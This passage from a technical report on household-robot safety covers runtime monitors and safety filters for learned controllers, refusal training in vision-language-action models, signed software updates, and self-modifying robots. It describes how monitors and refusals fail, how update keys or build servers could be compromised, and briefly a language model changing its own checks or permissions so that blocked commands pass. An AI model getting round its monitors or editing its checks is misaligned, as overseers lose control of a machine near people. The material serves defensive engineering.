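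Wheeled robots can also be dangerous. Humanoid.guide lists Memo's mass as 77 kg, so at 0.8 metres per second it would have about 25 joules of kinetic energy, more than two and a half times as much as the example robot. Sunday describes the hardware as powerful and says software sets hard limits on its speed.

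## Software monitors that check a learned controller

The example robot's speed limit is the same in an empty corridor as in one with a toddler in it, so the maker has to set it low enough to be safe around the toddler. A runtime monitor on the main computer can use the map and camera images to apply stricter limits near people and looser ones elsewhere, but it depends on the map and images being accurate.

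Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. A monitor checks the controller's commands during operation and replaces the bad ones, so engineers don't have to prove before the sale that the controller will always behave well. This suits learned controllers, because nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance that dates from the 1990s. It combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A decision module, also verified, chooses between them. On the example robot, one cycle would run as follows:

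1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as driving towards the kitchen at 0.8 metres per second.
2. The decision module predicts where the robot could be by the next check if it obeyed.
3. The module tests whether the backup controller could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over and brakes in a straight line.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the robot meets a release condition, such as standing still with a clear route ahead.

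The backup controller doesn't need to carry mugs or find the kitchen, so it can be simple enough to verify. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the skill but controls the motors only while the conditions for safe operation hold.

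The idea has worked outside the laboratory. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot. An advantage of the design is that the decision module needs a good model of the aircraft and the ground, but no model of whoever or whatever is flying.

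### When the switch must happen

A decision module that waits until the robot is about to touch a wall will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules.

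For the example robot, let D be the distance to the wall and v the speed. The decision module checks every T seconds, and the brakes take δ seconds to act. The learned controller can accelerate the robot at up to A, and the brakes decelerate it at b. If the module leaves the learned controller in charge now, it can't intervene until the next check, so braking may not begin for τ = T + δ seconds.

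In the worst case, the robot accelerates throughout that time. It covers vτ + ½Aτ², reaches a speed of v + Aτ, and then needs (v + Aτ)²/2b to stop. The learned controller can therefore stay in charge only if

D ≥ vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/2b

With T and δ both at 0.05 s, A at 1 m/s², b at 2 m/s² and a speed of 0.7 m/s, the required distance is 0.07 + 0.005 + 0.16 = 0.235 m. If the wall is any closer, the backup must take over.

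The braking distance from the present speed is about 0.12 metres, but a robot that switched to braking at that distance from the wall would hit it at 0.47 metres per second, because it would keep accelerating until the brakes acted.

The full rule works because each check allows for the time until the next one. If the test passes now and fails 0.05 seconds later, the robot still has room for the brakes to act and stop it. In the general version given by *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the module switches when the machine could leave its safe region within the next update period.

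The argument holds only if the backup works from every state in the safe set. Braking in a straight line is a good backup for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but humanoids have no backup as dependable. The stopping program that Sun and colleagues simulated often failed, so a decision module for that robot would have to keep it from entering states where the program fails.

If a simple backup controller isn't good enough, the maker can use a complex one and check its plans while the robot runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that these runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. Before the robot carries out a command, the backup plans a complete escape from the position the robot would reach. If the escape passes the check, the computer stores it and allows the command; otherwise,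 the robot carries out the last escape that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network, although the check still needs an accurate model of how the robot moves.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control forever in the traditional design, and they propose a way to switch back. If a household robot stayed stopped after every close approach to a wall, its owner would soon stop using it. But if the monitor returned control as soon as its test passed, the robot might alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second, which wears out the motors and brakes. The monitor can avoid this by keeping the robot stopped until it has a new route.

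### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it entirely, whereas a safety filter can make a small correction by choosing the closest permitted command.

The most common way to define "permitted" uses a control barrier function. Let x be the robot's state (its positions and speeds) and u the command. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then solves this problem many times a second:

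minimise ½‖u − u_requested‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the edge h can fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all, so the robot can't cross. For most robot models the condition is linear in u, so finding u is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind.

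*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the central theorem. If h meets certain mathematical conditions, any controller that always satisfies the inequality, and whose commands change continuously, keeps the robot in the safe set. If a disturbance such as a bump in the floor pushes the robot out, satisfying the same inequality brings it back, but this doesn't help if the robot has already hit someone.

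Now let the example robot drive towards a wall. The maker draws a stop line slightly in front of the wall, D is the distance to that line, and the command u is the robot's acceleration. The robot is safe if it can stop before the line, so

h = D − v²/2b

As the robot moves, D falls at the rate v and the braking distance v²/2b changes at the rate vu/b. This gives ḣ = −v − vu/b. With α(h) = γh, where γ sets how early the filter intervenes, the condition becomes

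u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

In one dimension, the nearest permitted command is the lower of the learned controller's command and this limit. The table uses b = 2 m/s², γ = 2 per second and a speed of 0.8 metres per second. In each row, the learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 0.5 m/s².

| Distance to stop line | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
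| 1.00 m | 0.84 m | 2.2 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 0.66 m | 0.50 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 0.56 m | 0.40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.36 m | 0.20 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 0.16 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

The filter doesn't restrict the robot's approach to the wall until the robot is 0.66 metres from the line, then limits it more and more until it allows only full braking. In practice the robot would slow down on the way and rarely need full braking. A Simplex switch would let the robot drive normally for longer and then make it brake at 2 m/s² at once, which would be more likely to spill the soup.

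### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is about equations that describe the robot only approximately. If a robot is at the edge of the safe set, moving at 0.8 metres per second and 0.16 metres from the line, the equations predict that it will stop exactly on the line. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | What happens instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
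| The brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s² | A slippery rug reduces this to 1.5 m/s² | It crosses the line at 0.40 m/s |
| The distance reading is correct | The camera overestimates it by 0.10 m | It crosses the line at 0.63 m/s |
| Braking starts immediately | Braking starts 0.1 s late | It crosses the line at 0.57 m/s |
| The obstacle stands still | A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | The person covers 0.64 m while the robot stops |

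The usual remedy is to put an upper bound on each error and design for the worst combination. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proves that its filter respects its limits as long as disturbances stay within such a bound. For the example robot, designing for the slippery rug raises the braking distance from 0.16 to 0.21 metres. Moving the stop line back to allow for the camera error and the delay adds another 0.18 metres. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot must then begin full braking 0.39 metres from the wall, so it moves slowly through a narrow hallway.

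Bounds don't help much with the errors that matter most in a home. If the camera misses a glass door, the distance error may be several metres, and a person the software hasn't detected doesn't appear in h.

A maker can also lose the guarantee if the robot's computer is too slow. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation of their filter for computers that can't solve the exact problem in time, but their proof covers only the exact version.

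Sometimes no permitted command exists. The example robot tips forward if it brakes harder than 1.4 m/s² while holding a heavy pot high in front. At the edge of the safe set, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, but at 1.4 or less to avoid tipping. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where such conflicts can arise, for robots with fairly simple equations of motion. In the example, the maker can avoid the conflict by assuming braking of only 1.4 m/s² whenever the robot carries something heavy, which raises the braking distance to 0.23 metres. A humanoid has dozens of joints and many possible contacts, so its conflicts are harder to find. The filter therefore needs a fallback for when its calculation has no answer.

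The maker must also choose γ, the stop line and the braking figure, and values that suit a bare kitchen floor may not suit a carpeted bedroom. Bao, Li and colleagues reported in *Not an Accident* (October 2026) that all seven filter algorithms they tested could fail under legitimate task requests.

### Rules and refusals in words

A safety filter checks only distances, speeds and forces, so it can miss a dangerous task. For example, a robot could hand a knife to a toddler slowly and smoothly, within every numerical limit. Makers try to prevent such acts by giving the robot's model written instructions, training it to refuse dangerous requests, or having another language model review its plans. These methods apply to robots that run on language models or on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written request directly into movements.

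*HazardArena* (2026) tested this on a real robot arm, a Franka Panda controlled by the vision-language-action model π₀. The benchmark has five families of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one dangerous instruction that needs much the same movements. The arm attempted 100 trials per condition. One version of π₀ had extra training on safe tasks only, while another also had training in refusal. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm completed the task.

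| Task family | Safe tasks, no refusal training | Dangerous tasks, no refusal training | Safe tasks, refusal training | Dangerous tasks, refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
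| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

Without refusal training, the arm completed dangerous tasks 86 percent as often as safe ones. Most failures on dangerous tasks probably came from lack of skill rather than caution, since the arm also failed more than half of the safe tasks. A more skilful model with the same training would do more harm. *HazardArena* notes that a failed grasp can prevent the harmful outcome even after the arm has begun the dangerous procedure.

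Refusal training made a big difference and had almost no effect on the safe tasks. Only 2 of the 500 dangerous trials ended in completion, which is a good result for training but would be a poor one for a safety function. If each of 100,000 robots received one such request a year, a failure rate of 0.4 percent would mean 400 dangerous completions. The true rate could also be higher. If the trials were independent, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of about 1.3 percent. The trials also covered only five kinds of danger, and a home contains many more.

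*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that language models that refuse requests in chat do not keep refusing them when they control a robot. A maker who cites a model's results on chat safety tests has therefore given only weak evidence that the model will refuse when it controls an arm.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) covers both physical and semantic safety. It generates varied scenes with hazards such as static clutter, and tests eight vision-language-action models on physical safety and two other models on reasoning about dangerous situations. Training on more diverse examples led to safer movements, although the models still had trouble completing their tasks. Such training makes unsafe movements less common, but it does not limit how unsafe a movement can be.

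Many dangers also can't be detected from a request's wording. "Bring me the soup, quickly" is polite but could make the robot tip over. Feng and colleagues point out that text-based guardrails alone don't verify that an action is within the robot's physical limits or suits its surroundings. They recommend checking whether the proposed action is physically feasible as well as checking the meaning of the request. A robot with an arm needs both checks because they catch different mistakes.

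A learned controller's own refusals fail all four tests of independence. They depend on the same camera images as its movements, so if the network mistakes a knife for a spoon, nothing triggers a refusal. They come from the same network on the same computer and have no separate way to stop the motors. Anyone who can replace the network can also replace the refusals, and further training, even for an unrelated task, might weaken them.

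A second language model that reviews plans can run on its own processor, which helps if the first model's processor crashes. But if it is a copy of the first model, it will probably misjudge the same situations. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering, cites experience from nuclear plants, where such shared software faults are the main concern about redundant systems failing together. Two language models from different companies would be better than two copies of one, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

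None of this makes refusals worthless. They may be the only protection on the robot that can stop it from handing over the knife.

### When a monitor deserves credit

The best argument for monitors is that they can act on context before anything goes wrong. The example robot's monitor could allow 0.5 metres per second in an empty corridor and 0.2 near a person. At 0.2, the robot can stop within its bumper's travel, before it pushes hard on the person. A torque limit or a fixed speed limit could prevent a hard push only by making the robot that slow everywhere.

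Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify a safety mechanism, such as a monitor, again each time the controller it supervises changes. This is a considerable advantage for a maker who replaces the network every month. For this to work, the monitor itself must stay the same, and no command may bypass it.

The monitor's weak point is perception, because it allows the corridor speed if the cameras miss a child. If the safety controller still enforces a fixed limit of 0.5 metres per second, and that speed is acceptable near a child, the monitor can only reduce the risk. But if the maker raises the fixed limit to 0.8 metres per second because the monitor slows the robot near people, the monitor becomes a safety function and needs the same performance level as any other protection against the same injury.

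A monitor deserves that credit only if it meets several conditions:

- It passes the four tests of independence, and the robot stops if the monitor fails.
- Its sensors have known failure rates, and missing or outdated readings also stop the robot. As Zheng and colleagues observe, a monitor can detect a violation only if the relevant information reaches it.
- Its backup works from every state in which the robot may find itself, or the monitor checks each escape before relying on it.
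- The maker has measured braking, delays and sensor errors on the real robot, with household floors and loads, and uses the worst values. Zheng and colleagues warn that a threshold estimated from tests is still only empirical evidence, even when the rest of the monitor has a formal proof.
- Engineers have fed it dangerous commands on purpose. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 representative trials without a miss.

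False alarms matter too, because people turn off protections that annoy them. The developers of the F-16 system ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and designed the system to act slightly later.

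Aviation already has a standard for this kind of protection, ASTM F3269, which covers runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term path to certifying controllers that engineers can't verify directly. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller that a monitor supervises.

The example robot's monitor fails all four tests of independence, so the maker should leave it out of the safety case, as Ding and colleagues did with their obstacle stop. The maker could still include the check for stopping before a wall if it ran on the safety controller with its own distance sensor, which is feasible because the check needs only a few multiplications and one division. The part that uses cameras to find people would stay on the main computer as an extra, and the fixed speed limit would stay at 0.5 metres per second.

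## How a software update is delivered and verified

One number in the safety controller's settings makes the example robot stop at 0.5 metres per second, and the maker's update service can replace that number. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes an update as essentially "authorized remote code execution", meaning that someone far away has permission to run a program of their choice on the machine, and does so. Most update technology exists to establish who has that permission.

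### From source code to a running robot

Suppose the maker wants the example robot to open kitchen drawers. The update, release 12, contains a new network for the learned controller, a new program for the main computer and new firmware (a device's built-in program) for the motor drives. Companies organise this work differently, but a careful maker might proceed as follows.

| Step | Who has authority | What they check |
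|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programmers and the colleagues who review their changes | Whether the code does what its author intended |
| Build | Engineers who run the build server, which turns code into installable files | Whether the files come from the reviewed code |
| Test | Test engineers | How robots behave with the exact files that customers will get |
| Approval | A release manager and a safety engineer | Test results and the risk assessment |
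| Signing | Holders of the signing keys | Whether these are the approved files |
| Distribution | Staff who run the update service | Which robots should get the release, and when |
| Download | The robot's updater program; the owner may postpone | File sizes and free storage |
| Verification | The updater, using keys and rules already in the robot | Signatures, version, robot model, expiry dates |
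| Installation | The updater and each processor's own loading program | Battery charge, posture, whether the gripper is empty |
| Restart | Each processor's bootloader, the program that starts the others | The signature again, and the lowest permitted version |
| Health check | The safety controller and the new software | Whether all parts start, respond and match |

People make the decisions up to distribution. After that the robot can only apply rules that the maker gave it earlier.

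Reviewers read source code, but the robot runs files built from it, so an attacker who controls the build server could add something that no reviewer has seen. To detect this, the maker can have two separate servers build the same code and compare the results. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in cars, is designed to work with in-toto, a framework in which each person or machine involved in producing the software signs a record of its step.

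In Moran's architecture, the organisation that operates the devices decides whether to put firmware on the update server and whether to start an update, and the firmware's author can't do either.

Distribution also gives the maker a last chance to test a release. Uptane advises carmakers to try a release on reserved vehicles before sending it to customers. The robot maker could then send release 12 to 1,000 of its 100,000 robots for a week, which gives 168,000 hours of operation. If the release has a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−1.68), or 81 percent. For a fault ten times rarer, the chance is 15 percent, yet that fault would appear more than twice a day across the full fleet.

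### Signatures and encryption

A digital signature links a file to a private key. The signer's computer calculates a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The robot holds the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to make them.

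RSA, an older method still in wide use, shows the arithmetic. In a toy version, the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signature is

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The robot reverses this with the public key,

16³ mod 33 = 4

and compares the result with the hash of the file it received. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the two numbers would differ and the robot would reject it. Anyone can work out d in this example, because 33 is obviously 3 × 11. Real keys use an n of 600 digits or more, which nobody can factor today.

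A large quantum computer could forge the digital signatures commonly used to verify updates. Moran therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures for start-up code that the maker can never change, and estimated in 2021 that the threat could arrive in about 2030 in the worst case. A robot sold this year and kept for eight years would still be running in 2034.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. This protects trade secrets and makes it harder to compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw an update repairs. But encryption doesn't show who approved the file. If all robots of one model share one secret key for encryption and decryption, anyone who extracts it from one robot can encrypt a false update for the rest. Moran's architecture requires protection against forgery and alteration but makes encryption optional. A secure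 web connection doesn't replace a signature either, because it identifies the server that sent the file, and an attacker may have taken over that server.

### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot verifies release 12 again every time the robot starts, because a check made only at download would not detect later changes to the robot's storage. The processor first runs a small program in permanent memory that verifies the bootloader. The bootloader verifies the operating system, which verifies the programs it runs. If any check fails, the start-up stops.

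The chain should include data as well as programs. Surve and colleagues, who count secure boot among the defences for robot hardware, cite research in which altered parameters and altered firmware each compromised basic safety properties of industrial robot controllers. Secure boot on the example robot therefore has to cover the speed setting and the learned controller's network. It checks only what the robot loads at startup, so it can't detect an attacker who later takes over a running program.

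Old releases are another problem, because their signatures stay valid. If release 11 has a security hole that release 12 closes, an attacker could send the robot release 11 and then exploit it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Once the counter is at 12, the robot refuses release 11 even though its signature is valid.

The counter can also stop the maker from undoing a bad release. If release 12 makes the arm shake, the robot will refuse release 11, even though going back to it would be the quickest fix. Uptane advises raising the counter whenever it is critical that nobody install the older version. To go back after that, the maker must re-sign the old software with a higher counter value, using keys it keeps offline. This is slow, but an attacker who controls only the update server can't do it.

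### Two copies and a health check

A power cut halfway through an installation could leave the robot with half a program. Moran requires that devices survive such interruptions, and the usual method is to keep two copies of the software:

1. The robot runs release 11 from copy A while the updater writes release 12 to copy B and verifies it.
2. The updater marks copy B as being on trial and restarts the computer.
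3. The bootloader verifies copy B and starts it. The safety controller keeps safe torque off active.
4. If the health check succeeds, copy B becomes the normal version, and the safety controller permits torque again.
5. If the check fails, or copy B doesn't finish starting after, say, three attempts, the bootloader goes back to copy A.

The robot must not raise its rollback counter before step 4, or it would reject its own backup. The bootloader is harder to protect with a backup because it chooses which copy to run. Moran assumes that makers generally won't update the bootloader, or will leave at least a minimal part of it unchanged, so a flaw in the unchanged code may last as long as the robot.

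A health check takes only seconds or minutes, so it can find a motor drive that doesn't respond but not a timer that overflows after 49.7 days. It is also weak if it relies only on the new software's report about itself, because faulty software may report no faults. The safety controller should run its own tests, such as confirming that safe torque off still works.

### Remote attestation

After the update, the maker wants to know which software each robot is running. A version number sent by the main computer is poor evidence, because an attacker who controls that computer can make it send any number.

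Remote attestation lets the maker's server check which software a robot has started. As the robot starts, it records a hash of each program in a protected chip before running that program. The server then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved release. The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old response.

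Uptane requires something similar but simpler. Each computer in the car signs a report of its installed software, and the server checks the signature and should also check that the report isn't a copy of an earlier one. Uptane cautions in its deployment advice that attackers who control a computer's key can sign false reports. Attestation with a protected chip makes that much harder, but it identifies only which software started, not how well that software behaves.

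### How three systems divide the authority to sign

The Update Framework (TUF) is a general specification for secure updates, and Uptane adapts it for cars. TUF divides authority among four roles. Each role signs metadata (small files that describe the software) and can require several signatures. The last column of the table lists Uptane's example numbers.

| Role | What it signs | Signatures required |
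|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for each role | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The hash and size of every file in a release | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current Targets files | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current Snapshot file | 1 of 2 |

A robot using TUF first checks for a newer list of trusted keys, which must have enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. It then fetches the Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets metadata in that order, followed by the software. It rejects any metadata that has too few valid signatures, has expired, or is older than the version it already has.

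The expiry dates help the robot detect a freeze attack, in which someone who controls the network keeps sending old but genuine metadata so that the robot never learns of a security fix. Uptane suggests that metadata announcing new software expire after about a day, while the list of trusted keys can last a year. The robot needs a trustworthy clock to check these dates, because expired metadata looks current if someone sets the clock back.

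TUF leaves the maker to decide what the robot does after detecting a freeze. If the robot stops working, a failure of the maker's server could disable the whole fleet, but if it keeps running, it may do so with a known flaw. The better default is probably to keep running and warn the owner, unless the robot already has information that its current version is dangerous.

Uptane also divides authority between two servers. The Image repository holds the software, and people sign its Targets metadata with offline keys. The Director repository automatically chooses which files each car should install, so its keys have to be online. A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if the metadata from both repositories match. An attacker who takes over the Director can choose among genuine files but can't add a new one.

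Small processors may use partial verification, which checks only the Director's signature. Uptane acknowledges that someone with the Director's signing key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on these processors. In a robot, some of the smallest processors are in the motor drives, which turn commands into torque, so a robot maker should spend a little more on processors that can check more than one signature.

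SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), the architecture Moran describes, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Each update has a signed manifest, a set of instructions that specifies the robot model, a sequence number, the installation commands and where to store each file. A device can require two signatures, one from the software's author and one from the device's operator. This suits a power station, where the author and operator are different companies. In a home, the maker usually has both roles, so the second signature adds little unless a separate group of employees controls the key for it.

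The SUIT manifest format is nearly a standard, but it was still a draft in June 2026, when Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) published version 37 of *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*. In *Protocol Action*, the IESG, the IETF's steering group, announced that it had approved a companion format that devices can use to report the result of an update.

### What a thief gains from one key

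TUF permits a maker to use a single key for everything, but calls this insecure. The table compares that setup with robots that require signatures from any two of three keys. It covers only attackers who can already deliver files to the robots, for instance by controlling the update server.

| Attacker's power | Single key, stolen | Two of three, one key stolen | Two of three, two keys stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
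| Install their own software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raise the speed limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pass off an old, flawed release as new | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replace the trusted keys and lock out the maker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Withhold updates | Yes, even without a key | Yes, even without a key | Yes, even without a key |

A thief who steals one of the three keys still needs a second. The maker can use the other two keys to sign a new list that leaves out the stolen one. The robot must count each key only once, as TUF requires, or the thief could sign twice with the same key.

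Suppose each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen during the robot's life. This figure is invented, and nobody can know the real one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two of the three keys is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12 percent, about a seventeenth of the risk with a single key. But if one theft in ten takes all three keys, perhaps because they are in the same safe, the chance rises to about 0.3 percent. As with the two channels of the speed limiter, the common cause dominates. Uptane recommends keeping the keys separate and suggests giving each one to a different administrator.

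Requiring only two of the three keys also lets the maker keep signing updates if it loses one. If all three were required, losing one would leave the robots without updates from then on.

Recovery is much harder once a thief has had enough keys to install software, because the thief's software may ignore the maker's new keys. Uptane recommends updating affected vehicles by hand, for example at a dealership. A home robot maker may not have dealerships, and updating 100,000 robots by hand at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours of work, not counting travel.

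### Why robots are harder to update than phones

A robot has to coordinate motors, unlike a phone, which also contains several processors. In the example robot, the main program, the learned controller's network, the safety controller's program, the drive firmware and the calibration data must all match. If each exists in three versions, there are 243 combinations, and the maker will have tested only a few.

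Suppose the new main program sends wheel speeds in millimetres per second, but the drive update failed and the old firmware still reads them as centimetres per second. A command of 300, meant as 0.3 metres per second, becomes 3 metres per second. The wheels accelerate towards their maximum of 1.5 metres per second until the safety controller stops them at 0.5. Both programs are genuine and work well with matching versions. Uptane calls deliberately causing such a combination a mix-and-match attack.

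Wrong calibration data can defeat the speed limit. The safety controller calculates speed from the wheels' rotation and their radius, which is 0.1 metres. If an update installs the settings for a model with a radius of 0.0625 metres, both channels read 0.5 metres per second when the robot is moving at 0.8, the same error that a shared clock running fast would cause. Uptane recommends listing the compatible hardware in the signed metadata, which would prevent this mistake.

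An update has to preserve or correctly convert the calibration data unique to each robot, such as the exact zero position of every arm joint. A 2-degree error at the shoulder puts a hand 0.6 metres from that joint about 2 centimetres out of place, enough to miss a drawer handle.

Updating every part or none would avoid mismatches, but Uptane doesn't guarantee this, and Moran considers it difficult with several processors. Uptane describes one method, a two-phase commit. A coordinating computer first has every processor store and verify its new software, then signals them to switch only when all of them are ready. Each processor therefore needs room for two copies, which a cheap motor drive may not have. The main computer also needs a lot of room, since a network with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 6 gigabytes, or 12 for two copies. Downloading one copy at 20 megabits per second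 takes 40 minutes.

If a processor fails during the switch, the safety controller can keep motor torque off until all versions match. This is safe for the example robot, but a humanoid would have to sit down before the installation began.

The timing of the installation matters for the same reason. Unlike a phone, a robot might be carrying hot soup when it restarts. The example robot should install release 12 only while it is docked and charged, with its arm folded and its gripper empty. Moran notes that a device may also need its user's confirmation for safety reasons. EU law will let owners postpone security updates, but an owner who keeps doing so leaves the vulnerability unpatched. Downloading the update in the background and installing it at the next charge would avoid most of the delay.

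### What verification cannot establish

Suppose an engineer sets the speed limit to 1.5 metres per second for a test on an empty track, and the setting ends up in release 12 by mistake. The reviewers miss it, and two key holders sign the release. The robot finds valid signatures, correct hashes, the right model and a newer version. Secure boot accepts the settings, and the health check passes because the robot is standing at its dock. Attestation then confirms that the robot is running exactly what the maker approved, even though the new limit lets it hit someone with nine times as much energy as the old one did.

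A malicious change can get through in the same way. The Uptane standard explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system from its scope. An attacker who controls the build server doesn't have to steal a key, because the key holders will sign the server's output. Requiring more signatures helps little if every signer relies on the same test report.

A reviewer can read the number 0.5 in a settings file, but nobody can tell by reading a network's 3 billion parameters that it will press too hard on a drawer with a child's fingers in it. That evidence has to come from tests on robots. The signature shows that the network in the customer's kitchen is the one the maker approved after those tests.

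## How robots change their own behaviour after sale

The example robot can still change after release 12 has passed its signature checks and started. It updates its map, stores its owner's preferences and recalibrates its joints. Some newer robots also learn from their own attempts, or run programs that a language model has written for them. Self-modification is a change to a robot's code, model or settings that the robot makes or initiates. Much of it can happen outside the signed-update process.

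### What changes and who starts it

| Change | What it alters | Who starts it | How it reaches the motors | Does it go through a signed update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map or preference | Stored data about the home | The owner, or the robot as it explores | The planner chooses another route | No |
| Calibration | Numbers that convert sensor readings into positions and speeds | The robot or a technician | The same command produces a different movement | Usually not |
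| Memory of past attempts | The information that the control model receives | The robot | The same model chooses different actions | No |
| Retrained control model | The network's weights, the numbers it learns in training | The maker, using data from robots in use | The same camera image leads to different targets | Yes, if the maker signs each version; no, if a training server sends weights directly or the model runs in the cloud |
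| Downloaded skill | The movements available | The owner, with a file from the maker or another developer | The robot performs the movement on request | Depends on the store |
| Code from a language model | The program for a task | The language model, after a request | The program sends movement commands | No |
| New tools, checks or permissions | The software that carries out or restricts actions | A language model or a training process | Commands that a check used to block can pass | Only if the robot requires approval first |

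A new map is usually harmless, but it can make a robot unsafe even when its programs stay the same. The example robot has no cliff sensors because its maker assumed a single level floor. If the owner moves house and the robot maps a landing at the top of the stairs, that assumption is no longer true, and the planner can send the robot there. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* points out that users often decide a robot's tasks and the areas where it works, and that both change frequently.

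A wrong wheel radius can come from the robot itself as well as from an update. Suppose the robot measures the radius by driving a known distance to its dock, and the wheels slip by 10 percent. It calculates a radius of 0.09 metres instead of 0.1, and a safety controller that uses this number lets the robot reach 0.56 metres per second.

### Control models that learn from their own attempts

In 2025 and 2026 several groups improved vision-language-action models on real robots through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used a fixed two-arm robot that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. Their method repeats a cycle:

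1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The training software marks each recorded action as good or bad, depending on whether it led to a better result than the prediction.
4. The control model trains on all the actions together with these marks. On the robot, it then receives the "good" mark as an input, so it tends to produce the better kind of action.

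The robot loses one point for each time step and many points for a failure, so a fast success always scores higher than a slow one. The score has no term for how hard the robot touches anything.

In the strictest test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues conclude that fairly little data can change a model's behaviour. This is useful to makers, but it is also a reason for caution, because the data might change other behaviour too.

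Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on 16 two-arm AgiBot G1 robots at once. During four hours of training, the server sent new weights to the robots after every 50 training steps. Training changed the part of the model that produces movements but not the part that interprets images and language. Signing and testing every version would be impractical for a household robot, so a maker that wanted its robots to learn this way would have to send updates less often or bypass the release process.

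*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method for training a model on data from up to 96 robots. The method uses recordings of the moments before a failure to find similar moments in successful attempts, then trains the model more heavily on what the robots did in those. With data from 96 robots, success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. A smaller experiment in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that robots can learn from few attempts.

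| Work | Tasks | Experience used for learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Folding one T-shirt to a strict standard | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |
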